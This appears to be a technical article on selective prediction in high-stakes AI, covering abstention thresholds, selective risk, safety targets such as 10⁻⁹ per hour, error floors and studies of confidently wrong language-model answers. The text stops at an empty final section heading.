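# Confident errors and how low abstention can push the error rate of high-stakes AI

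## How a system that may abstain works, and what error rates high-stakes work demands

In selective prediction, an AI system answers only the inputs it will probably get right and passes the rest to a person. Engineers also call this classification with a reject option. It suits work where a mistake does far more harm than a delay. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists finance, healthcare and law among the fields that increasingly use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to make decisions.

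If the system withholds its doubtful answers, the error rate among the remaining ones ought to fall. Safety-critical work may tolerate only one error in a hundred thousand, or much less, and four problems make such a rate hard to reach or confirm. The system gives some wrong answers with the highest confidence, confirming a low error rate takes very many labelled cases, the inputs change after testing, and an attacker can raise the system's confidence in a wrong answer.

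### The parts of the system

A model takes an input x, such as an X-ray or a loan application, and returns an answer f(x). A scoring function s gives that answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The operator picks a threshold τ. If s(x) is at least τ, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, it abstains and passes the case to a person.

The score can come from several sources. A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels assigns each label a probability, and the highest is the usual score. Free text has no such list, and one correct answer may have many wordings. Luo and colleagues have the language model state its confidence along with its answer. For systems that write image captions, *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to measure how well the caption matches the image. The score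 alone determines which cases a person sees, so a wrong answer that scores above the threshold gets no human check.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Write g(x) = 1 when the system answers and g(x) = 0 when it abstains, let y be the right answer, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then

coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R = E[1{f(x) ≠ y} · g(x)] / φ

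where 1{f(x) ≠ y} equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The two belong together, because a system that answers almost nothing can have a very low selective risk and be useless. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, accordingly puts a minimum coverage next to the ceiling on selective risk when setting conditions for AI output in safety-critical engineering.

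Suppose a model has answered ten questions, seven of them correctly. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that answer's score, so that the system gives that answer and all those above it.

| Threshold | Answer at this score | Wrong / given | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0 / 1 | 10% | 0% |
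| 0.97 | right | 0 / 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 0 / 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 1 / 4 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 1 / 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 1 / 6 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | right | 1 / 7 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 2 / 8 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 2 / 9 | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 3 / 10 | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. With no abstention, the error rate is 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes two of the three errors and one right answer, so selective risk falls to 14.3%. Each of the next three steps removes a right answer but keeps the error at 0.92, so selective risk climbs back to 25%. It reaches zero only when the threshold is above 0.92, where the system answers three questions in ten.

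The wrong answer at 0.92 is a confident error because its score is as high as that of most right answers. If it had scored 0.995, any threshold high enough to remove it would have made the system abstain every time, and the lowest possible selective risk would have been 14.3%. Large systems also have this kind of error floor.

A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which for a finite set of answers is the average of the selective risks in the last column. Here it is 0.153. If the same three errors had had the three lowest scores, the area would have been 0.065, and the system could have answered 70% of the questions without a mistake. Errors near the top of the list add the most to the area because a confident error stays in the answered set at nearly every threshold. By the weighting formula that Luo and colleagues use, an error in first place among ten answers adds about 29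 times as much as an error in last place. But the area averages over all levels of coverage, and only one end of the curve matters for an application with a very low target error rate.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers, so that answers with a confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. It ranks well if right answers score above wrong ones. Luo and colleagues argue that selective prediction depends on ranking, and that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary.

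Two small examples show that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for useful abstention. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only accept all of its answers or none. Halving the scores of the ten answers in the table ruins their calibration, since the most confident answer is right but now has a score of 0.495. The answers stay in the same order, however, so the risk-coverage curve does not change, and the operator only has to halve the threshold to get the same results.

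Calibration lets the operator set the threshold directly from the target error rate. With a perfectly calibrated score, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among the answers at or below 20%. If the score only ranks answers well, the operator must find the threshold from a calibration set of labelled cases kept apart from training, and may want a certificate, a statistical statement that selective risk stays under the target. Calibration is less useful at very low targets because it is hard to verify. A target of 0.001% would call for a threshold of 0.99999. Among answers with exactly that confidence, one would expect one error in 100,000, and hardly anyone has enough data to check that.

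### Chow's rule

The theory goes back to C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule follows from a comparison of costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost t, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer to x has probability p(x) of being right, then answering costs 1 − p(x) on average and abstaining costs t. Answering is the cheaper choice exactly when

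p(x) ≥ 1 − t.

If a wrong diagnosis costs fifty times as much as a specialist's review, t is 0.02 and the system should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. The rule is optimal in the sense that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs. (Chow counted errors as a share of all inputs, which equals coverage times selective risk. In the table, at a threshold of 0.80, that share is 10% where selective risk is 14.3%.)

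Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate varies with t. If loosening the rule from t = 0.010 to t = 0.011 lets the system answer another 2% of inputs, each of those answers has a 1.0% to 1.1% chance of being wrong, so the error rate over all inputs rises by about 0.02 percentage points. Adding up these increases from t = 0 gives the whole error rate without any labeled cases.

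Chow's rule would settle most of the difficulties with rare errors if p(x) were known, but a real model only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. Ordinary calibration is not enough to fix the problem. The model that assigns 0.70 to every input is calibrated on average, but 0.70 is not the probability of being right on each particular input, which is what Chow's p(x) means. Any score that ranked inputs in the same order as the true p(x) would produce the same risk-coverage curve. Chow's result is therefore compatible with the argument of Luo and colleagues, since the optimal score sorts inputs by their true chance of error.

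### Where very low targets come from

Chow's t expresses a cost, but safety engineers more often start from a target error rate, α, the highest selective risk that the application may have. The best-known very low target comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

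The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a safety standard that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it states that the figure is not an accident-rate goal.

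Meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is not enough by itself. The same guidance requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and the FAA generally refuses to treat a single failure as extremely improbable. The figure normally describes the probability of several failures happening together. A confident error that acted directly on the aircraft, with no other safeguard to catch it, would look very much like a single failure, and a low selective risk would probably not be an adequate defence.

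Industrial plants, railways and machinery follow a different scheme, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508. It covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too high. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two alternative limits on dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
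|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate that anyone may claim for such a system. The 2010 edition of the IEC standard is still in force. The draft of its successor, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the two separate tables and adds a clarification on artificial intelligence to the scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

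### A rate per hour and a rate per decision

The per-demand column is for functions that come into play no more than about once a year, like an emergency shutdown. The hourly column is for functions that work often or all the time. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints the IEC's own explanations, gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight control as examples. Selective risk belongs to neither column as it stands, because it is a rate per answer. To get from one kind of rate to another, one has to know how often the system acts:

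dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × probability of a dangerous failure per decision.

The upper limit for SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 demands. At one demand a year, that is one failure in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which nearly matches the upper limit in the hourly column. An AI system with the same failure probability that makes a million decisions a year would fail about a hundred times a year. A developer who likens an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per answer to SIL 4 is ignoring that this rate is safe only when demands are rare.

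A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a system that decides once a second an error probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per decision. For a system that pilots consult once in a flight of two and a half hours, the allowed error probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per consultation. Both calculations assume that every wrong answer is dangerous. If only one wrong answer in a thousand could cause the accident, the permitted error rate is a thousand times higher. What counts as one decision is also not always obvious. A camera system that misreads an object in one frame will probably misread it in the next, so sixty frames can't be counted as sixty independent decisions.

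### What the targets mean at a million decisions a year

Most uses of AI in offices, clinics and banks have no official figure like these, and the people in charge must choose α themselves. Multiplying by volume makes the choice more concrete. For a system that gives a million answers a year:

| Target error rate α | Wrong answers a year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 27 a day |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 a day |
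| 0.001% | 10 | one every five weeks |

At 10⁻⁹ per answer, the same system would make one error in a thousand years.

The number of errors a system makes equals the number of cases times coverage times selective risk. If a million cases arrive in a year, a system with 60% coverage and a selective risk of 0.1% makes 600 errors and leaves 400,000 cases to people, who also make mistakes. HSE assumes that a plant operator typically fails to take the right action in one demand out of ten, and in one out of a hundred at best. Responding to an alarm is a different job from reviewing a loan or a scan, so these figures are only a rough guide. But if the reviewers got even 1% of their cases wrong, they would add 4,000 errors to the system's 600, and a stricter threshold could raise the total by sending them more cases.

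## Why raising the threshold stops reducing errors

Raising the threshold lowers selective risk only while the answers it removes are wrong more often than those it keeps. Any system with more errors than its target allows must refuse some minimum share of its inputs, but that share is small for an accurate model. Wrong answers that score as high as the best right ones impose a harder limit.

### The least a system must refuse

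Suppose a model is wrong on 50,000 of a million inputs (5%) and the target error rate is 0.1%. If the confidence score ranked every wrong answer below every correct one, the system could meet the target with 49,050 refusals, all of them wrong answers. It would then give 950,950 answers, 950 of them wrong. No score could meet the target with fewer refusals, because every refusal already removes a wrong answer.

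The general bound follows from counting errors. Let μ be the base error rate, meaning the error rate with no abstention, and φ the coverage. If the system meets its target α, the answered inputs contribute at most αφ to μ. The refused inputs contribute at most 1 − φ, which happens if the model would have been wrong on all of them. Therefore

μ ≤ αφ + (1 − φ), and so abstention: 1 − φ ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

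With perfect ranking, a model with an error rate of μ = 5% would need to abstain on only 4.0% of cases to reach an error rate of 1% on the rest, 4.9% to reach 0.1%, and 5% to make no errors.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) extends the bound to graded errors, such as the share of fields that a language model gets wrong when it copies a document into a database. If the loss on any answer is at most M, the minimum abstention becomes (μ − α)/(M − α). This is higher than before because each refusal removes less error. With M at one third, the system would have to refuse 14.7% of inputs for the same model and target.

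The minimum abstention rate is high only for weak models. On one set of factual questions, the models that Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have to refuse at least 78% of the questions to meet a 10% error target. Kotte also checked 159 combinations of model, dataset and target in which the base error rate exceeded the target, and found no valid case of abstention below the minimum. Because the bound is a theorem, this result mostly confirms that the rates were calculated correctly.

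Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use the same arithmetic with the coverage fixed in advance. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c, its accuracy among those answers is at most p/c, or 1 if p exceeds c. They tested eight small language models on patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The best model named the right disease first in 4.6% of cases. If it answered only a tenth of the cases, at most 46% of those answers could be right, however good the confidence score, because the score only selects which answers to give and doesn't correct them.

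The ceiling soon stops mattering for a more accurate system. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that clinicians use, was right in 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases, so a perfect ranking could have selected a tenth of the cases with no errors among them. Jiang and colleagues ranked the cases by the gap between Exomiser's two highest scores, and only 29% of the top tenth were right, because this ranking placed some wrong answers above right ones.

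### What imperfect ranking costs

If the confidence score is unrelated to whether the answer is right, selective risk equals μ at every threshold, and the only way to meet a lower target is to refuse everything, as Kotte points out. For the model with 5% errors and a target of 0.1%, the abstention required can therefore lie anywhere between 4.9%, with a perfect ranking, and 100%, with an unrelated score. Kotte splits this abstention into the arithmetic minimum, the extra caused by poor ordering, and a further amount that arises only when errors are graded, rather than each answer being simply right or wrong. For instance, if the losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, a target of 0.25 has an arithmetic minimum of one third, but the model must refuse half the questions even with a perfect ranking.

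To see how good the ordering has to be, let a be the share of all right answers that score at or above the threshold, and b the share of all wrong answers that do. Then

R = μb / (μb + (1 − μ)a),

and R is at most α only if

a / b ≥ [μ / (1 − μ)] · [(1 − α) / α].

The table applies this to the model with 5% errors. Its last column assumes that the system still answers 600,000 of the million inputs.

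| Target error rate α | Required ratio a/b | Wrong answers it may let through, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 53 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 526 | 60 |
| 0.001% | 5,263 | 6 |

Each tenfold cut in the target calls for a tenfold better separation of right from wrong answers, although the arithmetic minimum hardly moves.

An operator with a fixed target wants the largest coverage that keeps selective risk below it, which is how *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the optimal strategy. The best possible score for this purpose is known in theory. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

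s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c(x) is the probability density of the input x among the cases that the model gets right, and p_w(x) its density among the cases that it gets wrong. For any share of right answers that the operator wants to keep, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. It puts inputs in the same order as the true probability of being right in Chow's rule, and it is just as unavailable in practice. Heng and Soh can only approximate it.

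### The error floor

As the threshold rises, a and b both shrink, and selective risk keeps falling only if b shrinks faster. Suppose that the ratio a/b never exceeds some value L at any threshold that leaves useful coverage. Then

R ≥ μ / (μ + (1 − μ)L)

at all of those thresholds, and the right-hand side is a lower limit on what abstention can achieve with that score. The error floor is the point at which the ratio stops improving.

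The clearest case is a tie at the highest score. Suppose the model gives its highest score to 600,000 of the million inputs and gets 300 of them wrong. With the threshold at that score, selective risk is 300 in 600,000, or 0.05%. With any higher threshold, the model answers nothing. Answering a random half of the tied inputs does not help, because the 300,000 answers would contain about 150 errors, which is the same rate. Lowering the threshold adds answers with lower scores, which are normally wrong more often, so selective risk cannot fall below 0.05%.

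Meeting a target of 0.01% then requires abstaining on every input. Even if we generously assume that the model is right on all 400,000 remaining inputs, answering everything would still give 300 errors in a million, or 0.03%.

By most standards this is an excellent score. If the model makes 50,000 errors, 49,700 of them fall below the top score and go to a person. The top group contains 63% of the right answers and 0.6% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 105. That is high enough for a target error rate of 0.1%, but a target of 0.01% requires a ratio of 526. To reach 0.01% with 600,000 answers still in the top group, a new score would have to move at least 240 of the group's 300 errors out and put right answers in their place.

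Rounding is one source of such ties. In half precision, a common 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.99976 rounds to 1, so all answers with a predicted chance of error below about 0.024% get the same score. A language model that outputs its confidence as a whole percentage has only 101 possible scores. Storing more digits breaks the ties, but it lowers the error floor only if the extra digits help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

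Selective risk can reach a floor even without exact ties between scores. If wrong answers make up a constant share of the answers with the highest scores, raising the threshold removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion, and selective risk stays the same. In practice, some confident errors survive even strict thresholds. In an image-classification experiment in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 images still included 8 of the 708 errors, although with a perfect ranking, 9,292 images could have been accepted without an error.

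The operator can't find the error floor from the scores alone. In the example, 600,000 answers have the same score, and the operator would need labelled cases to learn that 300 of them are wrong. The scores also don't show whether a different confidence score would work better. Jiang and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations with identical scores and overall accuracy, in which opposite choices of confidence score are best.

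### Where the gap to perfect ranking comes from

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a system falls short of a perfect ranking and sorts the causes into five terms. If a model is right on a share A of all inputs, a perfect ranking would give it an accuracy of 1 at any coverage c up to A, and A/c above that. The gap Δ(c) is this ideal accuracy minus the system's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

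In the earlier table of ten answers, the model is right 70% of the time. At 40% coverage, it gets three of four answers right, while a perfect ranking would get all four right, so the gap is 25 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the actual accuracy is 75% and the ideal is 87.5%, so the gap is 12.5 points. The average gap over all levels of coverage is 0.088, the difference between the two areas given there, 0.153 and 0.065. Whenever coverage is below the model's overall accuracy, a perfect ranking makes no errors, so the gap equals the selective risk. This is nearly always the case for an accurate model with a very low target.

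The bound is

Δ(c) ≤ noise + capacity + ranking + sampling + remainder.

Noise arises where the input does not determine the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, let η(x) be the probability that the right answer to x is yes. Even the best possible answer is then wrong with probability 1 − max{η(x), 1 − η(x)}, and the noise term is the average of this quantity over the answered inputs. Rabanser and Papernot took photographs from two standard collections that people had relabeled, and picked out those with the most disagreement. Accuracy at a given coverage fell as the labels became noisier. They also tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model on MMLU, a broad exam. The average gap was 0.107 on the whole exam, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. However, they sorted the questions by how well people and language models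 agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that are hard but have a clear answer.

The capacity term is the extra error a model makes because it is too simple to find the best possible answer. On photographs of everyday objects and car models, larger image networks came closer to the perfect ranking than a small one did. Going from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on MMLU from 59.6% to 74.5% but cut the average gap only from 0.107 to 0.082.

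Ranking is the part that a better confidence score could remove. Write η_h(x) for the probability that the model's own answer to x is right. The ranking term is

E[η_h(x) | the share c of inputs with the highest η_h] − E[η_h(x) | the share c that the system answers].

The gap is zero if the system answers exactly the inputs on which it is most likely to be right. Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of producing the confidence score on a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because it changed how the answers were ranked.

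They also tested whether a model's confidence leaves out information the model already has, by training a small second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. On an easy dataset with ten categories, the second network added almost nothing to the model's own confidence. It predicted errors noticeably better than confidence alone on a dataset with 100 categories, and the improvement was larger still on a dataset of car models. In these harder cases, the model's features contained usable signs of error that its confidence score did not reflect.

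The sampling term, C√(log(1/δ)/n), covers chance variation in measuring the gap on n test cases, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails and C is an unspecified constant. Quadrupling n halves the term. The remainder covers imperfect training, ties, noise in the choice of threshold and distribution shift, all of which can widen the gap in a deployed system.

The sum is only a loose upper bound on the gap. Noise is the chance that the best possible answer is wrong, and capacity is the model's additional chance of error. Averaged over the answered inputs, these two terms alone add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. An operator can use the terms as a list of causes but can't tell from them how much of the gap each one explains.

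The experiments also involve much higher error rates than safety-critical work allows. A floor of 0.05% would add only about 0.0005 to an average gap of 0.08, which comes mostly from ordinary errors. The experiments do support a distinction between errors from noise and errors from poor ranking, which matters at any error rate. If the 300 errors in the earlier example come from poor ranking, some score could separate them from the correct answers, but no score computed from the inputs can do so if noise gives each of the 600,000 inputs the same 0.05% chance of a wrong answer.

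### Why recalibration leaves the floor in place

Recalibrating a model's confidence scores changes neither the risk-coverage curve nor the error floor if the answers stay in the same order, as they did when the ten scores were halved earlier.

In the example with 600,000 tied answers, perfect recalibration would change their score from 1 to 0.9995. The operator could then see that a target of 0.01% is out of reach, but the 300 wrong answers would still have the same score as the 599,700 right ones.

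Some recalibration methods do harm by merging scores. Histogram binning sorts the scores into a few intervals and gives all answers in an interval the same value. Rounding has the same effect. If every score in the earlier table of ten answers were rounded down to one decimal place, the five most confident answers would all score 0.9, and one of them is wrong. The lowest selective risk any threshold could reach would rise from zero to 14.3%.

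Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by a constant T. This never changes the label that the model picks, and it can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are three or more labels. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system would accept the first input before the second. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order.

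Such swaps made little difference in the experiments. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on the photographs but left the gap largely unchanged, and the result for Gemma 3 was similar. Lowering the floor requires either new information about which answers are wrong or a different model.

### When abstention can remove every error

An error floor is not inevitable. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes conditions under which a system can answer a useful share of inputs and never be wrong.

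Suppose a part fails above some unknown pressure and holds below it. In tests, it held at every pressure up to 70 bar and failed at every pressure from 74 bar up. A system given these results can predict that the part will hold at 65 bar and fail at 80, with no possibility of error, and must abstain only between 70 and 74. More tests would narrow that interval.

The general method starts from a set F of candidate rules. The system discards every rule that contradicts a training example, and answers a new input only if all the remaining rules agree on it. The guarantee of zero errors depends on the input fully determining the right answer and on the true rule being in F. Correct training examples never eliminate the true rule, so any unanimous answer is the true rule's answer. No method that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs, because if two remaining rules disagree about an input,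 either could be the true one, and answering would risk an error.

Useful coverage requires a further assumption, that the training examples and the later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. For a finite set of |F| rules and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 1%, 10,000 examples guarantee that the system answers at least 93% of inputs, and 100,000 examples guarantee at least 99.3%. This is because if the remaining rules disagreed on a large share of inputs, the training examples would probably have included one of those inputs and eliminated at least one of the rules.

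The method avoids the error floor because it doesn't use a threshold on a confidence score. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that the best selection rule in their setting doesn't use one. A system may refuse an input even when nearly all the remaining rules give the same answer, because an error is possible if even one rule gives a different answer.

The number of examples needed grows with the number of candidate rules, and with infinitely many rules the guarantee can disappear. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the inputs lie on two facing arcs with the line running between them, the system has to refuse every new input, however many examples it has been trained on. But if the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the share of refused inputs shrinks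 towards zero as the number of examples, m, grows. However, the bound on that share contains the factor (log m)^(d²)/m, where d is the number of input variables. With ten variables and a million examples, (log m)^(d²) is about 10¹¹⁴, so the guarantee is of no practical use outside problems with very few variables.

The method works poorly for modern neural networks. With linear classifiers, the system can check an input by adding it to the training set, once with each label, and refusing to answer if linear rules can fit both versions. A large network can usually fit its training examples whichever label the new one has, so the same check would make the system refuse almost every input.

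Noise also removes the guarantee of zero errors. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) drop the assumption that some candidate rule is always right. They show that a system that can abstain can still match the best rule in its set on the inputs it answers, and that under certain conditions it refuses a smaller share of inputs as training data grow. But the system also makes any errors the best rule makes on the inputs it answers. The strategy requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which is often computationally infeasible, so in practice they approximate it.

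An error floor therefore depends on the model, the score and the kind of input, and is not inherent to abstention. In the example with a floor of 0.05%, a better model might get the 300 cases right, and a better score might separate them from the other 599,700 if they differ detectably. If the inputs do not determine the answer, neither will help, and the system needs more information about each case, such as a second scan or another laboratory test.

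## How often language models are confidently wrong

A language model's error floor depends on how many of its wrong answers get confidence scores as high as its top-scoring right ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 counted such answers. Most used short questions, and the error rates involved run to several percent, far more than safety-critical work could accept. The counts also depend on where the confidence score comes from.

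### Certainty in the model's own output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the answer's first token. Another score is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. Both scores can be too low when a right answer has several wordings, because the model divides the probability among them.

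Semantic entropy gets around this by comparing meanings. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. In the version that Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used, a second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share p_k of the answers lands in group k, the semantic entropy is

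H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they differ more, so low entropy counts as high confidence. With ten answers, a nine-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.33, and ten different answers give 2.3.

Ten identical answers from a model don't show that it would always give that answer. A model that gives a particular answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰).

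### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Sometimes a model is sure of a wrong answer because it learned a falsehood in training. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) excluded those cases and looked for confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly. Later that year, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search with more natural requests. Both studies used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions, and mainly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

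In *HACK*, a model counts as knowing an answer if it gives the right answer in all six tries, one always taking the most probable token and five with some randomness. By this test, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of those in Natural Questions. Nearly all the other questions got no right answers, and fewer than 6% got between one and five.

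Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again in different requests. They told the model to be truthful in some, imitated a hesitant user in others, and wrote one, with deliberate typos, about a student who only needed to pass a test. This time the models got 3–14% of the known questions wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Part of the effect may come from the format, since the knowledge test showed the model three worked examples and the new requests showed only one.

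To check that the models had stored the answers, researchers added a fixed vector to the models' internal activations. The vector pushes a model towards true statements without supplying any facts. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of the errors on questions the model had never got right. The two groups of errors seem to differ, although most errors on known questions remained.

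Finally, Simhi and colleagues separated certain answers from uncertain ones. For each confidence score, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the cut-off that minimized the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were above the cut-off, compared with 10–40% in the earlier study. The share varied a good deal depending on which score was used. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 39.6% with the first token's probability and 20.0% with semantic entropy.

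Some of the answers counted as "certain" were only moderately probable. In one of the earlier experiments, the best cut-off for Mistral was a probability of 0.5, and an operator with a strict target would set the threshold far higher. But in the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people actually use, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, was no better than the 9B version.

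Mistral had just answered each known question correctly six times in a row, but with the realistic requests it got about 9.2% of those from Natural Questions wrong. Since 39.6% of such errors were above the certainty cut-off, roughly 3.6% of all the known Natural Questions ended in a high-certainty error. On TriviaQA the figure is about 0.9%. If the system abstained below the cut-off, its selective risk (the error rate on the questions it answers) would be higher than these figures, because it would answer only some of the questions.

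### When every sample agrees on a wrong answer

Semantic entropy gives every question on which all the samples agree a zero, so these questions tie for the top score. Phillips and colleagues examined how much harm this does. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, the biomedical collection BioASQ and a set of open-ended medical exam questions called MedicalQA. They tested four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B). Each model gave one answer for grading and ten more to calculate the entropy.

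Qwen's entropy was at or near zero on a substantial fraction of TriviaQA questions, and it got some of these right and others wrong. Ministral was right half the time on BioASQ and had a visible error floor there. None of the entropy-based scores could bring its error rate down to 15% while it still answered a useful share of the questions. A threshold set on calibration questions to meet a strict target left the error rate on new questions well above that target.

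They then added a correctness probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that an answer will be right from the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. The probe needs labelled examples, here 700 for each model and collection. It gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Combining the probe's score with entropy lowered the floor for Ministral on BioASQ and brought error rates closer to their targets.

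The improvement was modest when semantic entropy was the starting point. The average gap to a perfect ranking, which was 0.088 for the ten answers in the earlier table, fell from 0.132 to 0.114. For target error rates from 5% to 30%, the actual error rate missed the target by an average of 6.1 percentage points instead of 7.1, a difference within the statistical noise. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, worsened slightly from 0.811 to 0.791. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Because it weights all such pairs equally, it can fall even when the order among the most confident answers improves, and that order is the only part of the ranking that affects a strict target.

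Adding the probe to semantic entropy narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking in seven of the twelve combinations of model and collection, and widened it in five. The worst case was Ministral on MedicalQA, where the model was right only 23% of the time and the gap grew from 0.161 to 0.271. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is seldom right. In *HACK*, too, probes caught more of the high-certainty errors than certainty scores did, but still missed many.

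These floors are imprecise because each test set had only 150 questions. A system that answered a third of them gave 50 answers, so a single error changed its selective risk by two percentage points. The experiment shows that semantic entropy can hit a floor in small models, but not where the floor would be for a large one. A large model might give fewer unanimous wrong answers, or it might give the same wrong answer more consistently.

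### Asking the model how sure it is

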